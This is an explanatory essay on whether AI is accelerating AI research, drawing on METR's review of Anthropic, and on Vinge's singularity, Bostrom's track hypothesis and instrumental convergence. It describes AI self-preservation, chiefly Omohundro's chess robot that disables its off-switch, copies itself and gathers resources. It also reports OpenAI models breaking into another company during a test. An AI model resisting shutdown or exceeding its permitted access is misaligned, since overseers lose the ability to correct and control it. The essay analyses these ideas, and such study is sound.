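METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would become a bottleneck that stopped further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout the study, so METR couldn't test what would happen if computing power for experiments stayed fixed while AI labour kept increasing.

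### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic published its own estimate in August of how much AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version of the same document was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

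This criticism is fair, since nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Not yet" was defensible as a statement about a formal threshold, but it made the gap seem much larger to readers.

Anthropic's August figure and METR's November one measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI. The AECI calculation compares progress now with progress before October 2025, so it includes every cause of the change. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, METR's result is compatible with AI contributing less than a twofold speedup.

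METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi quotes a stronger claim by Ajeya Cotra of METR about the situation in the autumn, that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

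Anthropic has largely accepted METR's account. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood under its safety policy.

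The public can't check most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and withholding the material also protects commercial secrets. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about that judgement.

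### Doubts about the doubling

AECI scores may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended research, because AECI consists mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI developers can train models directly on such tasks. Another study in METR's *Notes* shows how far test results can overstate practical ability. When program changes by recent AI agents passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, software maintainers would still have rejected about half of them.

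The true acceleration could also be larger than 1.9. METR notes that the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real effects, so it may miss some progress. METR also notes that some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen further.

Zvi notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably think that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before. That view is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't examine those models.

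A one-time jump in progress is a serious possibility. Suppose Anthropic found one very good way of training models in late 2025 and spent the following year applying it more widely. Progress would be faster for a while, and AI would write much of the code, but the speed-up might end once the method stopped producing gains. METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, which is consistent with this, but it also thinks AI has since become the main cause of the speed-up.

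Other people who follow AI closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi reports that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi wasn't surprised by the figures and thought they matched what AI companies had been saying. A surprising result deserves some extra scrutiny, but METR had also expected a smaller speed-up and changed its mind after seeing the data.

Even if AI caused the whole doubling, that wouldn't show that r is above 1. In the example where r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 7%. Efficiency would have to double ten times in a year, or nearly once a month, to double the growth rate this way. A twofold speed-up in one year is much easier to explain by AI taking over more of the work, which adds research labour regardless of r.

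If r is 1.2, the higher growth rate will keep rising slowly after AI has taken over all the work. If r is 0.75 and computing power stays constant, the rate will fall by half after five doublings of efficiency, which would cancel the whole speed-up. Until then, the two cases may look almost identical. METR's finding is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the process will keep accelerating.

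### Evidence that could settle the question

If AI labour is driving the acceleration, progress should speed up further as Claude leads more of the work than the 26% it led in August. If a single discovery was the cause, growth should stay near twice the old rate or fall back, even as automation increases. It will take time to tell which explanation is right, because METR's method gave a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 after about a year, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a speed-up of 2 from one of 2.5.

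METR studied only Anthropic, but other developers could provide a comparison. OpenAI would be an obvious second case, since it aims to have a model that can do AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. If companies that automate more of their research also speed up more, despite similar growth in computing, that would support the idea that AI is causing the speedup. The comparison would be rough because companies differ in talent and training methods, but it would be better than relying on one company's history.

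A company could also run an experiment, randomly assigning some research teams its best internal model and others a model from six months earlier. The difference in their results would be much better evidence than a survey or METR's guess of 80%. However, companies may be reluctant to slow down any of their teams. Discoveries would also spread between teams, which would make AI's contribution look smaller than it is.

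To learn whether the loop of AI systems improving AI can sustain itself, researchers need to measure r, the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. They could record how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of ability, and how much human and AI labour went into reducing it. They would also need to include tasks that can't be graded automatically, and hold the computing available for experiments constant or correct for its growth. If r stayed above 1 under those conditions, the case for continued acceleration would be strong. If r was below 1, progress could remain fast as long as companies kept adding computers, but better software alone wouldn't keep it accelerating.

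## Vinge's comparison with a black hole

Even if AI research keeps accelerating, forecasters might have a good idea of where it will lead. The belief that they can't comes largely from Vernor Vinge, who compared the arrival of superintelligence to a black hole.

### From "impenetrable" to "less knowable"

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He later recalled reasoning that once machines matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would soon stop coming from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". In January 1983, he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that history would then reach a turning point as "impenetrable" as the twisted space-time at a black hole's centre, and that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding".

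Vinge's 1993 essay is longer and more moderate. He called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and could describe the months after it only by analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals. But he also guessed that the minds living then would communicate at much higher bandwidths than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought people could make their best guesses about the period by considering what such minds would be like, which implies that some guesses are better than others.

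Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. Clock speeds did stall in about 2005, but chips kept gaining transistors. His range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has about four years left.

By 2005 he had weakened the claim again. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) gave two main reasons for choosing the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property is lost, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

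The function |x|, the size of x without its sign, has a mild mathematical singularity at zero. As x rises from −3 to 0, the function falls in a straight line from 3 to 0. Extending the line would give −1 next, but the function turns sharply and climbs back through 1, 2 and 3. The old formula, −x, stops working at zero, and the left half of the graph doesn't show what replaces it. Yet the new formula, x, is just as simple. History could likewise break with every existing trend and still be predictable to someone with a better model.

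### Characters cleverer than their author

Vinge encountered the problem of writing about superhuman intelligence long before he compared it with a black hole. In 1962, while still at school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his brain and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that his younger sister found the plot dull except for a chimpanzee that received the link first. He wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the chimpanzee story. When Vinge proposed a sequel about a superhumanly intelligent person, Campbell turned it down because, as Classics of Science Fiction (2025) retells it, nobody could write such a story.

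A highly intelligent character is hard to write because the intelligence has to appear on the page. An author can easily write that a physicist has discovered a new theory of gravity, but can't print the theory without discovering it first. Classics of Science Fiction calls Campbell's objection silly, since he had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs before either existed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a story told from inside a brilliant mind needs some brilliant thoughts, whereas a story about a rocket doesn't need a working one.

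Authors can write characters cleverer than themselves. They can spend a month on a reply that the character makes in a second, and a crime writer can choose the murderer before the detective starts work. These methods suit what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living.

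An author can't reproduce the reasoning of a strongly superhuman character, but can still describe the results as other people experience them, such as a disease disappearing or a war ending overnight. Campbell's objection therefore applies to a superior mind's thoughts, and doesn't show that nobody can foresee what that mind will achieve.

Vinge thought the difficulty applied to whole worlds as well as to characters. In *Omni* he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. By 1993 he thought that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even interplanetary empires now lay beyond it. But a novelist needs far more detail than a forecaster, who may only want to know whether people will still exist in 2100. To write a scene set in that year, the novelist has to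 know what people eat, fear and joke about.

### What physicists can predict about black holes

Two features of a black hole could represent an unknowable future: the singularity at its centre, where general relativity fails, and the event horizon, which hides the inside from everyone outside. Vinge's 1983 phrase refers to the centre, while AI company leaders now tend to talk about the event horizon.

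General relativity fails at the singularity, so physicists will probably need a quantum theory to describe conditions there, according to the encyclopedia article *Gravitational singularity*. If signals from a singularity could reach the rest of the universe, they might be impossible to calculate in advance, and predictions about everything they could affect would become unreliable.

In 1969 the British physicist Roger Penrose proposed the cosmic censorship conjecture, which holds that when an object collapses into a singularity, an event horizon always hides it. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and physicists have had to qualify it. In 1991 Stephen Hawking bet Kip Thorne and John Preskill that a singularity without a horizon was impossible. He conceded "on a technicality" in 1997, after computer simulations showed that one could form if the starting conditions were exactly right. They then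 made a new bet that excluded such special cases.

If Penrose is right, a black hole's event horizon seals off the region where general relativity fails, so people outside can still use the theory to make predictions. In discussions of AI, "event horizon" usually means almost the opposite, a point beyond which people can't make predictions.

In *Breakdown of Predictability in Gravitational Collapse* (1976), Hawking argued that black holes limit prediction even if every singularity is hidden. Black holes emit radiation that makes them slowly evaporate. By his calculation, this radiation depends only on the hole's mass, charge and spin, so it carries no other trace of what fell in. Even someone who knew exactly what had formed the hole couldn't calculate the exact state left after it evaporated. Hawking considered this a fundamental limit on prediction, in addition to the usual uncertainty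 of quantum mechanics.

Even so, Hawking could predict a great deal about the radiation. Under his rule, a black hole is equally likely to emit any arrangement of particles compatible with its mass, charge and spin. Some totals are still much more likely than others, just as two dice add up to seven more often than to two. He could predict, for example, that a black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, and that one with twice the mass is half as hot. He later changed his mind about the loss of information, and in 2004 he conceded another bet with Preskill. Most physicists who study the question now think the information survives, though they disagree about how it gets out.

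### How well the comparison fits

The essay *Is This the Singularity?* suggests that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy with gravity, and his 2005 slides support this. The details of the comparison still matter because others have drawn conclusions from it.

For an outside observer, a black hole is one of the most predictable objects in the sky. Once it has settled down, its mass, charge and spin determine everything that can be measured from outside. If a black hole with the Sun's mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would stay in the same orbit. Astronomers have followed a star through a 16-year orbit around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and they can calculate the star's future path.

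A black hole's effects on its surroundings can be predicted almost entirely from its mass, spin and charge, even though we can't see inside it. We have no good reason to expect that we could likewise predict almost everything about a superintelligence's effects while knowing nothing of its thoughts. Its effects would presumably depend on what it wanted and who had built it, which three numbers couldn't describe. The black hole is still an odd comparison for anyone arguing that the future will be unpredictable, though that doesn't show that the future will be predictable.

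People can't watch the future from outside, however, so an astronaut falling into a black hole is a better model for us. If the black hole doesn't spin, the singularity is a moment in her future once she is inside. She can't avoid it, and no light from it can reach her before she gets there.

According to general relativity, she would notice nothing special when she crossed the horizon of a large black hole. Gravity pulls harder on her feet than on her head, but at the horizon this difference is inversely proportional to the square of the hole's mass. For a hole ten times as massive as the Sun, the difference would be about 20 million times the Earth's gravity, and she would die well before reaching the horizon. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, with 6.5 billion times the Sun's mass, it would be too small to feel. After crossing that horizon, she would reach the singularity within about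 28 hours. Since 2012 some physicists have argued that quantum effects would destroy her at the horizon, but this is disputed.

The position of an event horizon also depends on the entire future. You are inside one if no light you send out will ever escape, and that depends on what happens after you send it. Suppose a shell of light with as much mass as the M87 black hole is closing in on you from every side. It will form a black hole when its radius has shrunk to about 18 light-hours. A flash you send out 18 hours before then will reach the shell just as the black hole forms, and will never escape.

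At the moment of the flash, the shell is still 36 light-hours away and the space around you is empty. No warning can reach you before the shell does, because the shell is travelling at the speed of light. Yet you are already at the event horizon. If something far away stopped the shell in time, your flash would escape and there would be no horizon, even though your surroundings at the moment of the flash would have been the same. So no local measurement can show that someone has crossed an event horizon.

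The comparison fits worst on prediction, the point that matters most. A horizon blocks signals, but we never receive signals from the future, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. We predict the future from what we know today, as when we expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Physicists reason about the inside of a black hole in the same way, without receiving any signal from it. The figure of 28 hours is one such prediction, which they could make even though the horizon prevents anyone outside from checking it.

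If the world after superintelligence is unknowable, it must be because the theories we use to reason about it fail, as general relativity does at a singularity, and not because of a horizon. Black holes provide no evidence about whether those theories will fail. To find out, we have to examine our theories of minds, economies and physics.

### Horizons that depend on the observer

In 1997 a member of an internet mailing list defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that this definition made the singularity relative to an observer and a moment. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity wouldn't occur for him, even amid immensely accelerated change. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the acceleration.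 He hoped people would then be less likely to use the idea as an excuse to close their minds.

Physics has horizons like this too. If a rocket keeps accelerating hard enough to give its crew their normal weight, light that sets out from more than about a light-year behind it will never catch up. The crew have a horizon that people at home don't. If the crew switch off the engine, the light eventually reaches them.

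People can enter Chislenko's "Concept Horizon" at many points, and its position keeps moving. He thought most people had already reached it because the development of modern civilisation was too complex for them to follow. His horizon and Sandberg's "prediction horizon" both depend on what people know, so better knowledge could push both back.

It also matters whether the limit on prediction is a fixed distance ahead or a fixed date. If we can never see more than ten years ahead, the limit moves forward with us and we never reach it. Vinge places the limit at the date when superhuman intelligence arrives, so the period forecasters can predict would shrink as that date approached.

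Hanson thought that our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. Similarly, weather forecasts are very good for tomorrow and fairly good for next week, but hardly better than the seasonal average three weeks ahead. Forecasters have used better satellites and computers to extend the range of useful forecasts by about a day per decade.

Forecasts might get gradually worse the further ahead they reach, like visibility in fog, and superintelligence might make them worsen faster. Alternatively, they could be good until superintelligence arrives and worthless immediately afterwards, as if a wall blocked the view. The population formula of 1960 failed gradually even though it contained a real mathematical singularity. One failed formula is weak evidence about superintelligence, but a gradual decline seems the more reasonable default until someone gives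 a reason to expect a sudden one.

### "Past the event horizon"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, revived the comparison in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Taken literally, this means there is no way back. No observation in 2025 could have established that, because a war, a worldwide ban or a long technical stall might still prove it false. Altman added that things were so far much less weird than one might expect. This is not evidence either way, because an astronaut could cross the event horizon of a large black hole without noticing.

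Fortune (2025) took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. People can check whether AI has reached that point. Altman made a more limited claim, that existing tools would help people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without help. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with his claim.

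Altman didn't think the future was unknowable, because the same essay contains dated forecasts. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The forecast for 2026 has held up well in mathematics. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) reports that AI systems have proposed solutions to several long-standing problems and often supplied the core insights, although Clark, as a co-founder of Anthropic, is not a neutral judge.

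Altman also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of exponential growth: a quantity that doubles every year will be about a thousand times as large in ten years and was about a thousandth as large ten years ago, whatever the date. Because the curve looks the same from every point, its shape gives no reason to place an event horizon at any of them.

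By July 2026 Altman was saying, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI can now improve itself and that its rapid progress may be hard to control. The remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот“* reports that experts disagree about whether the singularity has begun, and that they dispute whether and when a self-reinforcing loop will appear. The break-in showed that AI agents could act more independently than their developers expected, but not that they could improve themselves.

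Clark called his October 2026 lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok "Inside the Event Horizon". He used "singularity" to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and said there was now convincing evidence that it had begun. He expects all of science to accelerate in the coming years. If he is right, long declines in research productivity, such as the fall in new drugs per billion dollars, should start to reverse.

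Clark also cited an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which US output rises from about $31 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). This would require growth of about 9% a year. According to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, he admitted that the figure sounds absurd and said it assumed that AI would keep improving quickly. Because the scenario is extreme, a much lower figure in 2030 wouldn't prove him wrong.

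Clark's lecture quotes Vinge's essay but describes a much milder singularity. Vinge described a runaway "beyond any hope of control", while Clark said that AI was still under human control and that a few years remained to put safeguards in place. The published text of the lecture omits the word "old" from Vinge's line about discarding our old models, which makes it sound as if no models would work.

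In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* presents this as a warning about a point of no return. But Wang also wrote that what people did over the next year would greatly affect the future, and he urged the industry to change course. An astronaut past the event horizon will reach the singularity whichever way she steers, so his appeal makes sense only if people haven't yet crossed the horizon. Altman's essay also recommends a course of action, starting with making sure that AI systems reliably do what people want over the long term, so he can't have meant that the outcome was already settled.

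## The 1998 debate on what can be known afterwards

Robin Hanson wanted critics to examine Vinge's idea closely, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on it. According to Hanson's introduction, 13 of them did, Vinge replied, and the discussion then moved to a public mailing list for two weeks in September. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge noticed that Hanson's commenters mostly doubted that the world after superintelligence would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

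### Bostrom's case against strong unpredictability

Bostrom first argued that if strong unpredictability were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make superintelligence turn out well, because nobody could anticipate how today's actions would affect the world after it. For example, a company would have a reason to spend an extra year testing its system if this would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, but that reason depends on a prediction about the world after superintelligence.

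An unwelcome claim can still be true, so this doesn't refute strong unpredictability. But it does suggest that most people, including Vinge, don't really believe it. Vinge told his critics that a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one. Someone who believed in strong unpredictability might still want to prevent superintelligence altogether, just as a contented person might refuse to swap their life for whatever is in a sealed box.

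Bostrom then gave examples of what he thought people could predict. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would occupy a sphere with a radius of 500 light-years after a thousand years. Each time the travel time doubled, the volume would grow eightfold. In the long run, this is far slower than exponential growth, so even a civilisation that had grown explosively on Earth couldn't keep doubling its supply of matter at regular intervals.

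Astronomers haven't seen any such sphere. Vinge suggested that alien superintelligences might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom's prediction implies that we would still notice them. Perhaps none has arisen close enough to us, or perhaps some stay where they arose. A machine that can achieve its goal inside one building has little use for other stars, so the prediction depends on the goals superintelligences have.

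Bostrom also thought economic theory would apply if several independent superintelligences competed. For example, none would willingly pay more for energy than it was worth to them. But he suspected there might be only one superintelligence, in which case theories of competition would help little.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom's most ambitious argument was that people could predict the future after superintelligence from its creators' values.

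1. People will create the first superintelligence, or will become superintelligent themselves.
2. They will therefore be able to influence its values.
3. A superintelligence won't change its most fundamental values.
4. Its technology will let it make the world conform to them.
5. Only a few values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold at the time.
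6. So the world will probably settle into one of a few states, one for each plausible value.

He called this the track hypothesis, because events that got onto a track would follow it to the end, and he called the end states attractors. An attractor is like the bottom of a bowl, where a marble released anywhere inside the bowl comes to rest. With five bowls on a table, we can list five places where the marble might stop without knowing which bowl it will fall into or what path it will take.

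Someone who knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine how it would feel. Bostrom accepted that future minds might in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop people from predicting many aspects of their behaviour.

The weakest premise is that creators can pass on their values. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could end up with unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one.

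A machine can produce a bad outcome that nobody chose. Suppose a city wants more places for its residents to sit and tells a machine to maximise the number of benches. The code has no errors and the machine pursues exactly the goal it was given, but the city gets something it never wanted. Human values are hard to state completely, so mistakes like this could be the normal result. Developers today also have less direct control than Bostrom suggests, because they train a system on huge numbers of examples and then have to work out from its behaviour what it has learned to aim for.

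Frequent mistakes would make the track hypothesis much less useful. Suppose there are five plausible values, and creators have a 90% chance of passing on the one they intend. A forecaster can then put 90% of the probability on five futures. If the chance is only 10%, most of the probability falls on futures that result from mistakes, and there are far more possible mistakes than plausible values. A machine could pursue a mistaken goal, such as making benches, as persistently as an intended one, such as making people happy. The world would therefore still follow a track, but the forecaster couldn't list the possible tracks.

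Bostrom was more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He says that *if* designers can give a superintelligent agent a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. He adds that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This makes the park-bench machine much easier to explain than it was in 1998.

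Yudkowsky rejected the third premise in 1998. He thought superintelligences would work out what was truly good and act on it, so the goals their creators had chosen wouldn't last. He also took the most extreme position on prediction. When asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet he was fairly sure the result would be good, which is itself a major prediction about a world he said he couldn't model. He later abandoned this view and became known for warning that a superintelligence would probably not share human values.

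### Goldfish and ants

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superintelligence with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that this assumes a single ranking of minds, in which no creature can understand one much higher up. Theories of language, logic and computation instead distinguish sharply between general systems and narrow ones. A goldfish doesn't understand us because it can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people can think abstractly and so may be able to understand the general nature of much more capable minds.

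Computer science has an exact version of this threshold. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. Damien Sullivan, another of Hanson's guests, compared the gap between people and superintelligences to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He thought a superintelligence's ideas would be beyond our understanding only if the gap were like the one between a computer and a wristwatch.

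But time and memory matter in practice. Reading an argument with a billion steps would take almost 32 years at one step per second, without sleep. Hanson pointed out that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. This helps if different people can check different parts of the argument, but some arguments may not divide that way.

Hanson's reply is also of limited use for prediction, because it supports the view that people could understand a superintelligence's ideas once somebody had explained them, and a forecaster needs the ideas in advance. Thousands of students learn the theory of relativity every year, though hardly anyone in 1900 could have predicted it.

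His doubts about a single ranking look stronger now than they did in 1998, because AI systems have turned out to be very uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some tasks and far below human ability at others. Such a system can't be placed above or below us on one scale. But a superintelligence by definition outperforms people at nearly everything, so it can more or less be ranked above us, and the lack of a single scale is little reason to worry less about it.

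In the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney asked what it would mean for an insect to understand a person. Insects probably don't understand anything in our sense, but their instincts amount to a model of the world. A butterfly's instincts lead it to flowers and away from large animals. Its simple model of humans as a possible threat works, because some of the people who approach it are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years. Finney concluded that even if we are like ants to a superintelligence, we may be able to predict the parts of its behaviour that are simple enough for us to describe.

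This is a good argument against strong unpredictability, but the insects' success is less reassuring than it seems. The instincts that help ants find crumbs near a picnic don't warn them of a bulldozer. Finney also draws his examples from species that have survived. The Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of perhaps trillions in the 1870s, and the last confirmed sighting of a living one was in 1902. Farmers had probably wiped it out unintentionally by ploughing the river valleys where it laid its eggs. Its instincts had worked until then, but they failed against the new human activity that affected it most.

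Insects also acquired their models over many generations, as natural selection removed the individuals whose instincts were wrong. People may not get many attempts at learning to live with a superintelligence. But unlike insects, we can reason about situations that have never occurred.

### Futures that physics rules out

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, suggested starting with what a superintelligence couldn't do. If signals could travel faster than light, special relativity implies that people could send messages into the past. There is no evidence that this happens, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible for any mind. A superintelligence that left Earth in 2100 therefore couldn't be more than 100 light-years away in 2200. This prediction is firmer than Bostrom's expanding sphere because it only sets an upper limit and doesn't depend on whether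 the superintelligence would want to leave.

Some limits on technology follow from long-known laws. In 1982 physicists used only basic facts of quantum mechanics, familiar since the 1920s, to prove that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. Nielsen concluded that we can learn a lot about the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be.

He also gave an example from computing, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to find out whether a circuit made of simple logic gates outputs 0 or 1. A computer given a full list of the gates can work through them one at a time, but in this problem it gets only a short set of rules for generating the circuit. A few thousand symbols can describe a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ gates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve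 every case quickly, so even a superintelligence couldn't write one that does.

Nielsen went too far in saying that the proof also covers quantum computers. Nobody has proved that case, although most experts would expect it to hold. Even for ordinary computers, the result only rules out a method that is fast in every case, so a superintelligence might find shortcuts for all the circuits it cared about.

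Strong unpredictability already exempts physics, and physical limits like these leave open almost everything people want to know. Special relativity, for example, is equally compatible with a world where everyone is happy and one where everyone is dead. Nielsen acknowledged that such constraints weren't the most interesting ones, and was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economies.

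### Vinge's answer

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first was that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for a few more years. The second, which he called the mild form of his view, was that this would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Something "less understandable" can still be partly understood, so the mild form does not amount to strong unpredictability. Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, although his intuition still supported the stronger version. He also recalled suggesting that any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity, but he thought Nielsen had given good examples of goals that would remain unattainable.

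He even described a superintelligence that people might partly understand. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human mind but draw on an enormous number of unconscious processes, so it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might then be able to follow its decisions and discuss them with it, but they could not check the hunches behind them.

Like Chislenko, Michael Lorrey thought the limit of prediction would keep moving, because people who became more intelligent would also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that the limit would be more like a horizon for anyone who became superhuman. But he doubted that they would still be the same person, and compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. Lorrey's argument also doesn't apply to people who don't become more intelligent.

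Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. He thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can't picture. Vinge thought superhuman machines might appear within decades and bring about such a world a few years later.

Vinge expected such speed because minds can replace slow trials with fast simulations. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die. People can test an idea in their heads thousands of times faster, and computers can run such tests faster still. Hanson objected that economic growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any increase in the speed of brains, and that faster computers had not sped up growth much. Like his point about Moore's law, this is weak evidence about computers that could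 do all of the thinking.

By 16 September Hanson had given up, writing that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little harsh, because the mild claim would be false if superintelligence brought only the kind of progress that well-informed people had been able to follow in the past. But nobody in the debate suggested how to measure whether progress was understandable, so it would be hard to tell whether Vinge was right.

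The concession had little effect on how people described Vinge's idea. In 2007 he gave a talk about futures in which no singularity occurs. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarized him as expecting a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". Hanson had asked Vinge to give up the word "unknowable", though its use here may have been Brand's choice rather than Vinge's.

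### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's tracks depend on knowing what a superintelligence values. Ten years after the debate, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a way to predict some of its behaviour without knowing its values. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless people explicitly counteract them. In its best-known example, a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

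The robot doesn't need to fear death to behave like this. Suppose its only goal is to win games, and it expects to win 90% of them. If it stays on for another 1,000 games, it will win about 900. If its owner turns it off today, it will win none. Disabling the switch might take as long as playing ten games, which would still leave it with about 891 wins, so a robot that only compares the totals will disable the switch.

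Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else, as people earn money to buy food. The thesis is that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

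Bostrom thinks this way of predicting becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them. The goldfish comparison suggests the opposite. A weak chess robot might never work out that the switch matters, so its behaviour towards the switch could be anything. However, the predictions are very general. We might be able to predict that a superintelligence will try to stay in existence, but not how. IEET says only that the thesis makes superintelligent AIs "slightly more predictable".

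The thesis also supports the third premise of the track hypothesis, that a superintelligence won't change its fundamental values. A machine that wants benches will expect fewer benches if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to keep its goal. Bostrom lists exceptions. A machine might change its final goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, because others wanted it to, or because it had a goal about what kind of agent to become. It might also discard part of a goal if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. The first exception could matter if several superintelligences had to deal with one another, and it would make the final state harder to predict from their original values.

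### Machines with random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, which he first circulated as *Instrumental Convergence?*. He imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random, and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He found that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

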